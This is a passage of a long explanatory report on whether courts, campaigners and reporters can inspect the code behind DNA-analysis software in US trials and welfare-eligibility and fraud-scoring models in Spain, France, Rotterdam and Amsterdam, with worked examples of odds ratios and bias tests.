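Eighteen other courts had refused to order disclosure, but the judges found that many of them had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling. The court in that case had cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin had worked on both.

The judges also reasoned that a likelihood ratio is harder to check than a breathalyser reading, which someone can compare with a blood test. New Jersey's highest court had already ordered disclosure of a breathalyser's code in 2008, and reviewers had found errors in it. The need to examine TrueAllele's code seemed even greater to the judges.

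The judges overstated some of their other evidence. Early in the opinion, they wrote that analysts had discovered errors in STRmix, a competing DNA program, after its developers had to reveal the code. Much later, they acknowledged that testing had found the errors first. They also mentioned false results in 60 cases, but the newspaper report they relied on, quoted in a footnote, said the original and corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same.

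STRmix (2021) published corrections to what Pickett's supporters had told the court. Cybergenetics reported in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) that prosecutors had asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the court had relied on incorrect information. The company's own list, *TrueAllele Cases* (2025), includes no admissibility ruling or testimony from New Jersey up to April 2025, so the dispute over Pickett's evidence apparently never produced a ruling there on whether TrueAllele was reliable.

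### Reviews that found no errors

Defence experts read TrueAllele's code in another case, *United States v. Ellis*, after a federal court in Pennsylvania allowed a review. One of them later testified for Hunter Anderson, whom prosecutors had charged with illegally possessing a gun. TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson's DNA on the gun.

The expert had wanted more access in *Ellis* than he received. At Anderson's hearing he didn't identify any specific error in TrueAllele, and Anderson's lawyers didn't ask for permission to use confidential findings from the earlier review. A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines. At that rate TrueAllele would have about a thousand errors, but the defence couldn't show that any error affected a likelihood ratio.

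In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the TrueAllele evidence was reliable enough to use at trial, and that the defence hadn't needed the code to test it. Judge Bove explained in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) that scientists can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program wrongly includes someone else. Anderson's lawyers had been offered the DNA profiles in his case, about 27,000 other profiles and a computer running TrueAllele. They also had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code.

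This partly answers the New Jersey judges' worry that a likelihood ratio has no true value. Tests on known mixtures can reveal false matches, but they can't establish whether a ratio of 11.5 trillion should have been 11.5 billion. That difference would hardly matter to most jurors, but a mistake that turned 0.5 into 50 would matter a great deal, because it would turn evidence in a defendant's favour into evidence against him.

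Cybergenetics had also run Anderson's data through five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios. This is better evidence than another study by Perlin, since a coding error found only in TrueAllele should have made its ratio differ from the others. The evidence would be stronger still if someone other than Cybergenetics had run the programs.

Experts in another New Jersey case could read the code but not run it. Prosecutors had charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four people and wanted to use results from two versions of STRmix. Adams reviewed the older version, and Paul Martin, another software expert, also reviewed code for the defence. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), neither could step through the program to watch it process Caneiro's samples. They found no bugs, and Martin called the code "quite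 good".

Adams then turned down paid work reviewing the newer version. He testified that people kept citing his earlier reviews as evidence that STRmix was reliable, while confidentiality orders stopped him from explaining how limited those reviews had been. He felt that another restricted review would make him complicit.

After twelve days of testimony and argument in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), Judge Lemieux ruled that prosecutors could use the STRmix results. He complained that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but hadn't completed one.

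Lemieux was right that the defence hadn't found a fault, but the defence may not have been able to do a full review. The public defenders argued that proper independent checking can account for up to half the cost of building a program, far more than they could spend on one client. They also admitted that they couldn't have done all of that checking even with unrestricted access to the code.

Adams found that FST's code differed from the method the laboratory had published. He didn't need to read every line to find this. Rothstein's task in Houston was harder because reproducing a score also required other people's data. In a DNA case, the defence usually has the sample that matters. An independent expert who could read the code and run the laboratory's exact version on that sample could test whether a suspicious line changed the result. Anderson's lawyers could run TrueAllele but couldn't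 read its code, while Caneiro's experts could read the code in their case but couldn't run it.

### American rules on software evidence

Defendants in the United States have no general right to source code. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. The *Anderson* ruling lets prosecutors in the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware meet this standard without producing TrueAllele's code. Bove said that a reliability hearing isn't a way to obtain documents. A judge could still order a code review under other rules, as happened in *Ellis*.

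The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* were applying the old *Frye* test, which depends on whether scientists generally accept a method. The state's criminal courts used that test until 2023, as *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* explains in Criminal Legal News, and now follow an approach closer to the federal one. The argument that a defendant needs to examine the evidence against him doesn't depend on which test a court uses, but prosecutors can now argue that *Pickett* no longer applies because it was decided under the old test.

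Courts have usually accepted TrueAllele evidence. In *Appellate Decisions* (2026), Cybergenetics counts more than fifty rulings admitting it and nine appeals upholding the software's reliability. *Pickett* isn't among them, because the judges in that case decided only whether the defence could see the code. TrueAllele has also helped defendants. Cybergenetics says its analysis helped exonerate Darryl Pinkins, who had spent 25 years in prison in Indiana for rape.

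In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. Under the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027. The rule could stop a prosecutor from showing jurors a program's output without an expert to defend the method. It wouldn't have helped Anderson, because the founder of Cybergenetics had testified at his hearing and Rule 702 already applied. The proposal doesn't require anyone to disclose source code.

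## Spain and France: source code of benefits software as a public record

People in Spain and France can request government software under freedom-of-information law, even if they aren't involved in a lawsuit. Campaigners in both countries have used this right to seek the programs behind welfare benefits. In Spain, the foundation Civio won the right in court to see the source code of a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity. In France, the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net obtained old versions of a score that helps officials choose which households on benefits to check. The responsible agency later published the current version itself.

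### How BOSCO decides

Spain's *bono social* takes 35 per cent off the energy charge on a vulnerable household's electricity bill, or 50 per cent if the household is poor enough to count as severely vulnerable. The income limit depends on household size and is higher if, for example, a member has a disability or has suffered gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension.

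People apply to their electricity company, whose staff type the household's details into BOSCO, a program the energy ministry launched in November 2017. BOSCO consults government databases and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, that she doesn't, or that it couldn't check. The company has to follow the result.

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) describes this process in detail in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). The judges thought it reasonable to keep an applicant's income and family circumstances from the company. But when BOSCO finds that an applicant doesn't qualify, it gives no reason, and the applicant has no other way to get one.

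BOSCO has no learned weights, because its programmers translated the regulations into fixed rules. They could still have made mistakes. For example, if a programmer applied the income limit to everyone before checking for large families, BOSCO would refuse every large family above the limit, although the regulations entitle all large families to the discount.

### Errors found without the code

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code, and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry didn't reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which hears such disputes. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered the state's intellectual property. The ministry produced a functional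 analysis of what BOSCO did and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

The same year, Civio revealed that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio told the courts that the program refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the regulations didn't require.

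Civio found these errors without the code. The case files Civio has published include both of the ministry's documents, so anyone can compare them with the regulations to look for mistakes in BOSCO's design. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes programmers made when turning the design into code. New York's DNA laboratory, for example, published an account of its software that left out a step in the code.

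The first judge to hear Civio's case thought the two documents showed that BOSCO worked correctly, and dismissed the claim of errors as unfounded. The judge added that when BOSCO couldn't check someone's eligibility, the applicant could send in documents instead. But the ministerial order quoted in the Supreme Court's judgment requires the company to reject the application in that situation and pass on the reason BOSCO returns.

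### The government's security evidence

Civio lost in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024. Both courts relied on intellectual property and on two technical reports about security.

The official who heads the unit that runs BOSCO wrote one of the reports, and Civio's side could question it at a hearing. He warned that an attacker with the code could look for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The ministry would have no patch ready and might not notice the attack. The attacker could read or change applicants' records, which include their incomes, their disabilities and whether they are victims of gender violence or terrorism. The courts also worried about the tax and social security databases that BOSCO consults. The National Cryptologic Centre wrote the other report and concluded that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application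 more severe.

Civio called these arguments "bizarre", including the official's warnings that intruders might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or access applicants' personal data. This was unfair, since the danger to victims of violence is serious. The appeal judges also pointed out that Civio could have brought its own technical evidence. But the evidence showed much more clearly that disclosure carries some risk than how large that risk was for BOSCO.

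### Judgment 1119/2025

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It ruled that the lower courts had not weighed the risk of disclosure against the public interest in it, which Spain's transparency law requires. It couldn't reopen the finding that disclosure was risky, because it hears only points of law. But if a danger common to all software were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could obtain a public body's source code.

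The judges added that disclosure can improve security, because outsiders may find flaws that the developers missed. They noted that the code of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, was public. The app shows that the state can publish code that deals with sensitive matters, though it isn't a very close comparison for a program that consults tax records.

The court accepted that copyright protects BOSCO, a point Civio had already conceded. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their costs, and the judges thought this mattered much less for a program the state had created to carry out its own duties. The government had also cited economic and monetary policy as a reason for secrecy, but the court found no reasoning to support this.

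In favor of disclosure, the judges put most weight on how BOSCO makes decisions. Without reasons, a refused applicant has trouble making an effective complaint, and errors in the program are harder to detect. An automated error also has a "multiplier effect", since the program repeats it in every similar case. Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly, so apart from lawsuits, the public needed to see the code to check them. A description of BOSCO's functions wasn't enough, because nobody could use it to confirm that each instruction in the code followed the regulations.

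The government's best argument was that the eligibility rules are already public, so a refused applicant only has to prove that she meets them, not show where the program went wrong. That works for someone who knows the rules and complains to the consumer authorities, but not for a widow who assumes the computer was right.

The court granted Civio access to all of BOSCO's source code. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part that makes the decision. That part would have let Civio compare the rules in the code with the regulations, while revealing less about how BOSCO connects to other databases. But Civio couldn't have checked what the program does to the data before applying the rules.

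The judges declared access to public information a constitutional right, but said that transparency may "sometimes" require disclosing source code and that courts must weigh the interests in each case. A company that wrote a program and hoped to sell it elsewhere would have a stronger claim to secrecy than the Spanish state had. Civio interprets the ruling more broadly, saying it now applies to "any, any algorithm" that public bodies use and that affects citizens.

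The judges also suggested conditions to reduce the risk to the state's intellectual property, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality. If the government imposed them, Civio could look for errors, but other people couldn't check its work. Civio would be in a similar position to the American experts who read DNA software under protective orders.

It is unclear whether the government has handed over the code, and if so in what form. In August 2026, Civio's page on the case still listed the judgment as the latest development. The page described the judgment as a chance to look for further errors, but didn't report that Civio had received the code or found anything in it.

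### France's score for households on benefits

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees the local offices that pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million French households. Every month a program scores each household on the risk that it has received too much money. Inspectors see a list of files with the highest scores at the top.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the agency built the current version. CNAF took 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random and labelled each by whether they had found an overpayment totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. About 18 per cent of the files had one. The agency then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that COMPAS's owner says it also uses.

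In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks. This was less than 1 per cent of the agency's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other organisations' records. But the score accounted for 46 per cent of the checks that inspectors made in person. The agency classified 7 per cent of the cases selected by score as fraud, and it says it uses the score to look for mistakes in what people declare.

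The choice of label affects who gets checked. The agency ignored underpayments because it estimates that only 10 per cent of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60 per cent of overpayments. The €600 threshold also raises the score of people who receive more money, as the agency acknowledges, because a household on €50 a month can hardly be overpaid by €100 a month.

### Which versions the public could see

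In 2022 La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked the agency for every variable in the score, with its cut-offs and statistical weight. This was better than asking for source code alone, because the weights can be blank in the code. In March 2023 the agency released parts of the code for older versions. La Quadrature du Net has since given the court the variables and weights of the 2010 and 2014 versions.

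The agency withheld the 2018 version, which its offices used from late 2019 until the end of 2025, so people could study only the scores that it had stopped using.

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the four programs of the new version, including the weights. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), presented the new score as more transparent. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), CNAF's lawyers still defended the secrecy of the current code in court and didn't mention that it was now on the agency's website.

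La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version again on 28 January. CNAF's website now has a table of that version's variables and weights, *Modèle DMDE 2018*, apparently posted after the request. The table shows that the old score treated single parents as a separate category, and that their estimated odds of a large overpayment were 1.7 times those of couples with children, other things being equal.

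### Scoring two households

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A household with a 20 per cent chance of a large overpayment has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the CNAF's model, each fact about a household multiplies its odds by a published number called an odds ratio:

odds = starting value × odds ratio 1 × odds ratio 2 × …

The code adds up coefficients instead, but the result is the same, because each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio.

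The current version combines two models, one for the period before the agency began pre-filling people's incomes on the forms for two benefits and one for the period since. CNAF (2026) reports that people now accept 96 per cent of these forms unchanged. This example uses the second model's numbers because only that model will remain from March 2027.

The Martins and the Petits are invented couples who both receive the *prime d'activité*, a benefit for people in low-paid work. They differ only in the ways shown in the table.

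| | The Martins | Odds ratio | The Petits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Both work | 0.8 | One partner doesn't work | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 at home | No | 1 | Yes | 2.1 |
| All benefits, per month | €100 | 1 | €700 | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité*, per month | €100 | 1.5 | €200 | 2 |
| Income, as a multiple of the minimum wage | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Product | | 0.96 | | 9.83 |

The starting value is the same for both couples, so the Petits' odds of a large overpayment are about ten times the Martins'. If the Martins had a 5 per cent chance, the model would give the Petits about 35 per cent. The Petits will be much higher on the inspectors' list.

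They can also find out why. Their 20-year-old counts for more than any other factor in the table, and without a child that age their odds would fall by more than half. CNAF explains that a child stops counting as a dependant after earning more than 55 per cent of the minimum wage, and that parents may forget to report the earnings. In its random sample, 32 per cent of households with a child over 19 had a large overpayment, compared with 17 per cent of other households.

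This gives the Petits an explanation but little to contest. If the facts are right, they have nothing to correct, and a high score leads only to a check, which may find that they have done nothing wrong. They could object to the agency using such facts to choose whom to check, as campaigners have done in court.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to scrap the score. They argue that the score discriminates directly, by using legally protected characteristics, and indirectly, by using other facts that single out protected groups. French law prohibits discrimination based on family situation, sex, nationality and economic vulnerability, among other things.

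The agency replies that it has removed sex, address and nationality from the new version, along with records of people's previous checks and contacts with its offices. It says it kept sensitive facts only where the benefit rules explain their connection with overpayments. It says it cannot avoid using facts about income because most of the benefits at risk depend on income. It also argues that random checks would put more pressure on households with no income, which have less to get wrong when they declare their income.

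La Quadrature du Net answers that using people's income to calculate their benefits does not harm them, but using it to decide whether to investigate them does. The published weights confirm that the score uses income in this second way. The judges will have to decide whether the agency's reasons are good enough to make this lawful.

Outsiders can also use the weights to check the campaigners' claims. Their brief lists alimony among the facts that count against separated families, with an odds ratio of 1.9 in the first model. But according to the brief, the ratio is the same whether or not a household has declared any alimony. Only households that never have to answer the question avoid it, so the ratio is poor evidence that the score penalises separated parents.

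Indirect discrimination is harder to see in the weights. The new version has no variable for nationality or single parenthood. But an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which covered everyone on benefits in 2024, found that single parents and people from outside the EU were over-represented among the highest 5 per cent of scores. Single mothers were over-represented even among single parents. Nobody could have measured this from the code without the households' records. In minutes from November 2025, published by CNAF (2025), members of the agency's ethics group used single parents as their example of possible discriminatory bias.

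According to La Quadrature du Net, the agency told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. This is a weak answer, because only the agency has the data to do a better study. But over-representation alone doesn't prove that the score is unfair, because these groups may really have more overpayments. The random checks could help settle this if the agency published their results for each group.

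The two sides also disagree about how much the score matters. The agency says that inspectors also use other information and plan their visits partly to save travel. The campaigners quote the ethics group's minutes, which record that inspectors check almost all of the files in the top 1 per cent of scores.

The case is apparently still undecided. In a statement published by the trade-union federation Solidaires, the campaigners welcomed the release of the code but said that transparency alone wasn't enough. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across Europe.

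### Why reading the code works here

Civio wants to know whether BOSCO follows the regulations. The regulations and the program are both lists of conditions, so a programmer and a lawyer can compare them one by one. If the code denies the discount to a widow who is entitled to it under the regulations, they can prove the error by pointing to the line responsible, without statistics or anyone's personal data.

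Anyone who has the weights of the CNAF's score can see how each fact about a household affects it. The earlier model has only 17 variables and the later one 11, and each variable has a separate effect. In the later model, having a child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, whatever else is true of the household. The agency says it chose this kind of model partly to make the score easier to understand.

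A large learned model has no equivalent of the 2.1. The same fact would pass through millions or billions of weights, and its effect would depend on everything else about the household. Even someone with the code and weights couldn't read a general rule about older children from them, and would have to run the model on many households and compare the results.

Reading the code won't reveal errors in the data, though. If the tax office has recorded the wrong income for an applicant, BOSCO may refuse her the discount even though its code is correct.

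## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: two welfare-fraud models opened to reporters

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which people on benefits to investigate. The model was much harder to understand than the French score. Reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained it and ran it on thousands of people to see which ones it rated as high risk. They later examined a model that Amsterdam had designed to be fair and easy to understand, and dropped after a pilot in 2023.

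### How the reporters got Rotterdam's model

The newsroom sent more than 100 public-records requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), an account by one of the team, puts the number of countries at eight. The reporters contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam shared its code.

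Rotterdam also released a list of the model's variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The reporters used this material for a partial audit, which they describe in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. But the city had held back the trained model, so they couldn't calculate anyone's score, just as no one could use the lender's formula with *a* and *b* left blank.

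The city argued that cheats could use the trained model to avoid detection. The reporters replied that people can't change their age, which was the most influential variable in the model. They call the city's argument "completely baseless", which is slightly overstated because the model also counted how often someone had emailed the city, which people can change. An independent committee heard their appeal in September 2022, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city invited the reporters to a meeting and agreed to hand over the model.

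Rotterdam never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a chart for each variable, and the reporters found the real records in the page's code. The records didn't include names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city admitted that "this should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the reporters kept it for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication. The people in the records had no say in the disclosure or in the decision to keep the data. The reporters say the data made their tests more robust but wasn't essential.

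### How the model scored people

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood and knowledge of Dutch. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of them were caseworkers' judgements. Others included the length of someone's last relationship and whether they played sports.

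The model consists of 500 decision trees. In each tree, the answers to up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person lead to a number. In training, each new tree is built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

One tree might split people by sex, then split women by whether they have children and men by their Dutch skills. In that tree, having a child changes a woman's score but not a man's. Another tree might split both men and women by whether they have children, but only among people under 40. This is why nobody can read a general rule about children from the model, even with access to all 500 trees.

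Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients by score each year. It treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to bring in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

The documents and code revealed some faults without any testing. Caseworkers could write a general comment about a person, but the model recorded only whether they had written one. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as one praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their comments. About half the people in the training data had a "0" for their language, and the city couldn't say what the 0 meant.

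### Changing one trait at a time

To measure how being a woman affected the scores, the reporters made two copies of the training data, which covered 12,707 people. They made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, changed nothing else, and ran the model on both. Any difference in the scores had to come from the change of sex. Kroll and colleagues had proposed the same kind of test for a lender.

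The model flagged 1.25 times as many people when everyone in the data was listed as a woman as when everyone was listed as a man. This change produced a gap of nearly 0.02 in average scores, while the real women and men differed by only 0.01, so comparing the real groups would have hidden part of the effect. The real women must have had other traits that lowered their scores, perhaps better Dutch.

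Parenthood gave the opposite result. Parents made up 1.7 times as large a share of the high-risk group as of the training data. But when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the model flagged only 1.09 times the usual share of people. Most of the gap between parents and other people therefore came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

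About 20 variables concerned language. When the reporters changed them all at once, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The city pointed out that knowledge of Dutch isn't a perfect proxy for ethnicity, because some people born in the Netherlands also struggle to read and write. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it a form of indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk based on language.

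The source code helped the reporters design these tests. They had to change some variables together, because a person listed as having no children can't also be listed as having two. They found more than 130 rules of this kind by reading the code and studying the data. Some of their test profiles were still unlikely, such as parents over 60 with young children, and the model may never have scored anyone like that in practice. To check that their findings didn't depend on the leaked records, the reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

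They also invented a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed several of his traits in turn. A higher position in this table means a higher risk, and the model treated anyone above 27,000 as high risk.

| Change | Places moved | Position out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| A woman instead of a man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
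| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The woman at the bottom of the table has done nothing suspicious. Her money troubles take her over the line only because the reporters added them last, and in another order the size of each step would change. The positions are estimates, because the reporters didn't have everyone's scores and simulated 30,000 from the average and spread that the city had given them.

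### What the training data could and couldn't reveal

People under 27 made up 6.93 per cent of Rotterdam's benefit recipients. A representative training sample of 12,707 would have included about 880 of them, but the actual sample included 52. Age still affected the model's scores more than any other variable, and young people received higher scores. If a handful of those 52 had been cheating, the model could have learned to rate every young recipient as a higher risk.

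The city had picked some of the people in the training data at random, investigated others after anonymous tips, and checked whole categories, such as all the men in one postcode area. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. The label "fraud" also covered honest mistakes, so the model learned to predict who would fill in a form wrongly as well as who would cheat.

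Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If 21 of 100 people chosen at random had broken a rule, about 32 of 100 chosen by the model would have, and the number investigated needlessly would fall from 79 to about 68. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the improvement is small for such an intrusive system.

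The leaked records didn't include the labels, which showed what investigators had found, so the reporters couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. In the training data, people who hadn't passed the Dutch-language requirement were almost twice as likely to get a high-risk score as people who had. Suppose the model flags 200 out of 1,000 people who haven't passed and 100 out of 1,000 who have. If investigators find something wrong in 100 of the first 200 cases and 50 of the other 100, a flag is equally reliable for both groups. If they find something in only 40 of the 200, flags are much less reliable for people who haven't passed.

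The reporters asked for those results, but the city refused. ProPublica had the opposite problem with COMPAS, because it knew who had been arrested again but couldn't run the formula. Labels alone wouldn't have settled the matter in Rotterdam, because investigators find more fraud in the groups they check more often. The best evidence would have been the results of the random checks for each group.

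### Two people with their scores

*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) describes the case of Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the model selected for investigation in 2021. Investigators asked why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. They closed the case after more than five months and found no wrongdoing.

The reporters later let her enter her details into a working copy of the model. The score started at 0.35, the score of an average person. Changing male to female raised her score from just above 0.4 to 0.51, and her final score was 0.64, which was high risk. Her score also rose because she had a son, although he was an adult who lived elsewhere. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a mistake in his COMPAS file, could have used a tool like this to show a parole board how the mistake had affected his score. But Ceelie had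 no mistake to correct, and her case was already closed. She said she was considering suing the city.

A man whom the article calls Oran won in court after the city accused him of fraud over a monthly loan from a relative and decided to withhold €6,000 from his benefits. He cleared his name in June 2021 after two appeals, and the city refunded the money. The risk scores he had requested took five months to arrive and put him among the highest 15 per cent, partly because of his postcode and his history of depression. But his file showed that the city had investigated him as part of a check on single men, not because of the model. He won because he could contest the accusation about the loan, and the scores played no part in the result.

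People could request their scores under European data-protection law, but a score of 0.64 would have meant little to them until the reporters published their work. Anyone can now explore the model on the website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who defends freedom-of-information requests as a check on algorithms, told Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that people need to know the reason for a decision to challenge it, and that they should know it "before it's too late." In Rotterdam, the public got the full explanation six years after the city started using the model and about two years after it had stopped.

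### Amsterdam's readable model

In early 2023 the reporters asked Amsterdam for the documents, code and data behind a similar project called Smart Check. To their surprise, the city complied immediately. It had spent years trying to avoid the faults of earlier systems and had little reason to hide the result.

Smart Check screened new applications for benefits. Amsterdam wanted it to replace the caseworkers who decided which applications needed an investigation, and hoped it would send investigators fewer cases but more that warranted investigation. More than half of the existing investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city predicted the model would also save €2.4 million a year.

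The model used only 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which typically learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results. The curve for assets, for example, shows how much a given amount raises or lowers the score. Rudin wants courts to use a similar kind of model instead of COMPAS. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

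Amsterdam gave the reporters several versions of the model. They also needed applicants' records to measure how often the model was wrong about different groups, but data-protection law prevented the city from releasing those records. The reporters therefore designed tests for the city to run on its own computers. The city returned the numbers of right and wrong flags for eight groups, before and after it changed the model. Rotterdam had offered to let the reporters run tests on a disconnected computer in its basement, but then backed out.

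### Comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants

Lighthouse Reports published these percentages for the original Smart Check model. For every 10,000 applicants in each group, they amount to:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,304 (53.04%) | 3,458 (34.58%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 (17.68%) | 1,370 (13.70%) |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often and wrongly flagged about 30 per cent more of them. But only one in three flags on non-Dutch applicants was wrong, compared with two in five on Dutch applicants. An official who wanted flags to be equally reliable for both groups would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

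As with COMPAS, the measures disagree because the groups differ. Here, city staff judged that more of the non-Dutch applications needed an investigation. The staff may have judged one group less accurately than the other, but nobody can check this from these numbers.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, shown in the second row of the table. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that this harm should fall equally on every group. It saw the share of flags that are wrong as a measure of the model's efficiency instead.

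The choice is reasonable, but the city's measure understates the difference for innocent applicants. The reporters also published false positive rates of 43.88 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86 per cent for Dutch ones, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant was about 70 per cent more likely to come under suspicion than an innocent Dutch one. The gap on the city's measure was only 30 per cent because staff judged a smaller share of the non-Dutch group to be innocent.

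### Reweighting the data

The city's data scientists tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. They grouped people by Western and non-Western nationality, where the gap was even larger. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone in the non-Western group.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones needed an investigation. The data scientists count each of those 40 as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83. Among the applicants who didn't need an investigation, they count each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. Half of each group now appears to need an investigation, so the model is less likely to treat a fact associated with nationality as a warning sign.

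In tests on earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap between them in how reliable a flag was. The model had also been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew too. The city hadn't checked the results for parents and learned about the problem from the reporters.

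Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. Such combined effects were large in Rotterdam. The model there flagged more than five times as many people when the reporters made everyone in the data a migrant mother as when they made everyone a single Dutch man. In Amsterdam, the reporters had error figures for only one characteristic at a time, so they couldn't calculate how often the model was wrong about migrant mothers.

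### The pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. In the original tests, both biases had been the reverse. The model also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing them.

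The reporters could partly explain the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data needed an investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many problems there were, and the city could have compensated by raising the pass mark above 0.56. The reporters found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, because there were fewer than 1,600 applications to divide into groups.

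Amsterdam had published the facts the model used and picked a type of model that people could read. Neither step showed that the model would fail, and even the city's tests on earlier applicants had given good results. The city found out only when it piloted the model on new applicants and checked how it did.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that he later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with an "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted another year to improve it. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by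 the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. The model had produced roughly the same pattern in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought, with some justification, that this made the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

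### Critics who didn't want a better model

Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even if the pilot had gone well. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, met city staff several times from late 2021 and persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

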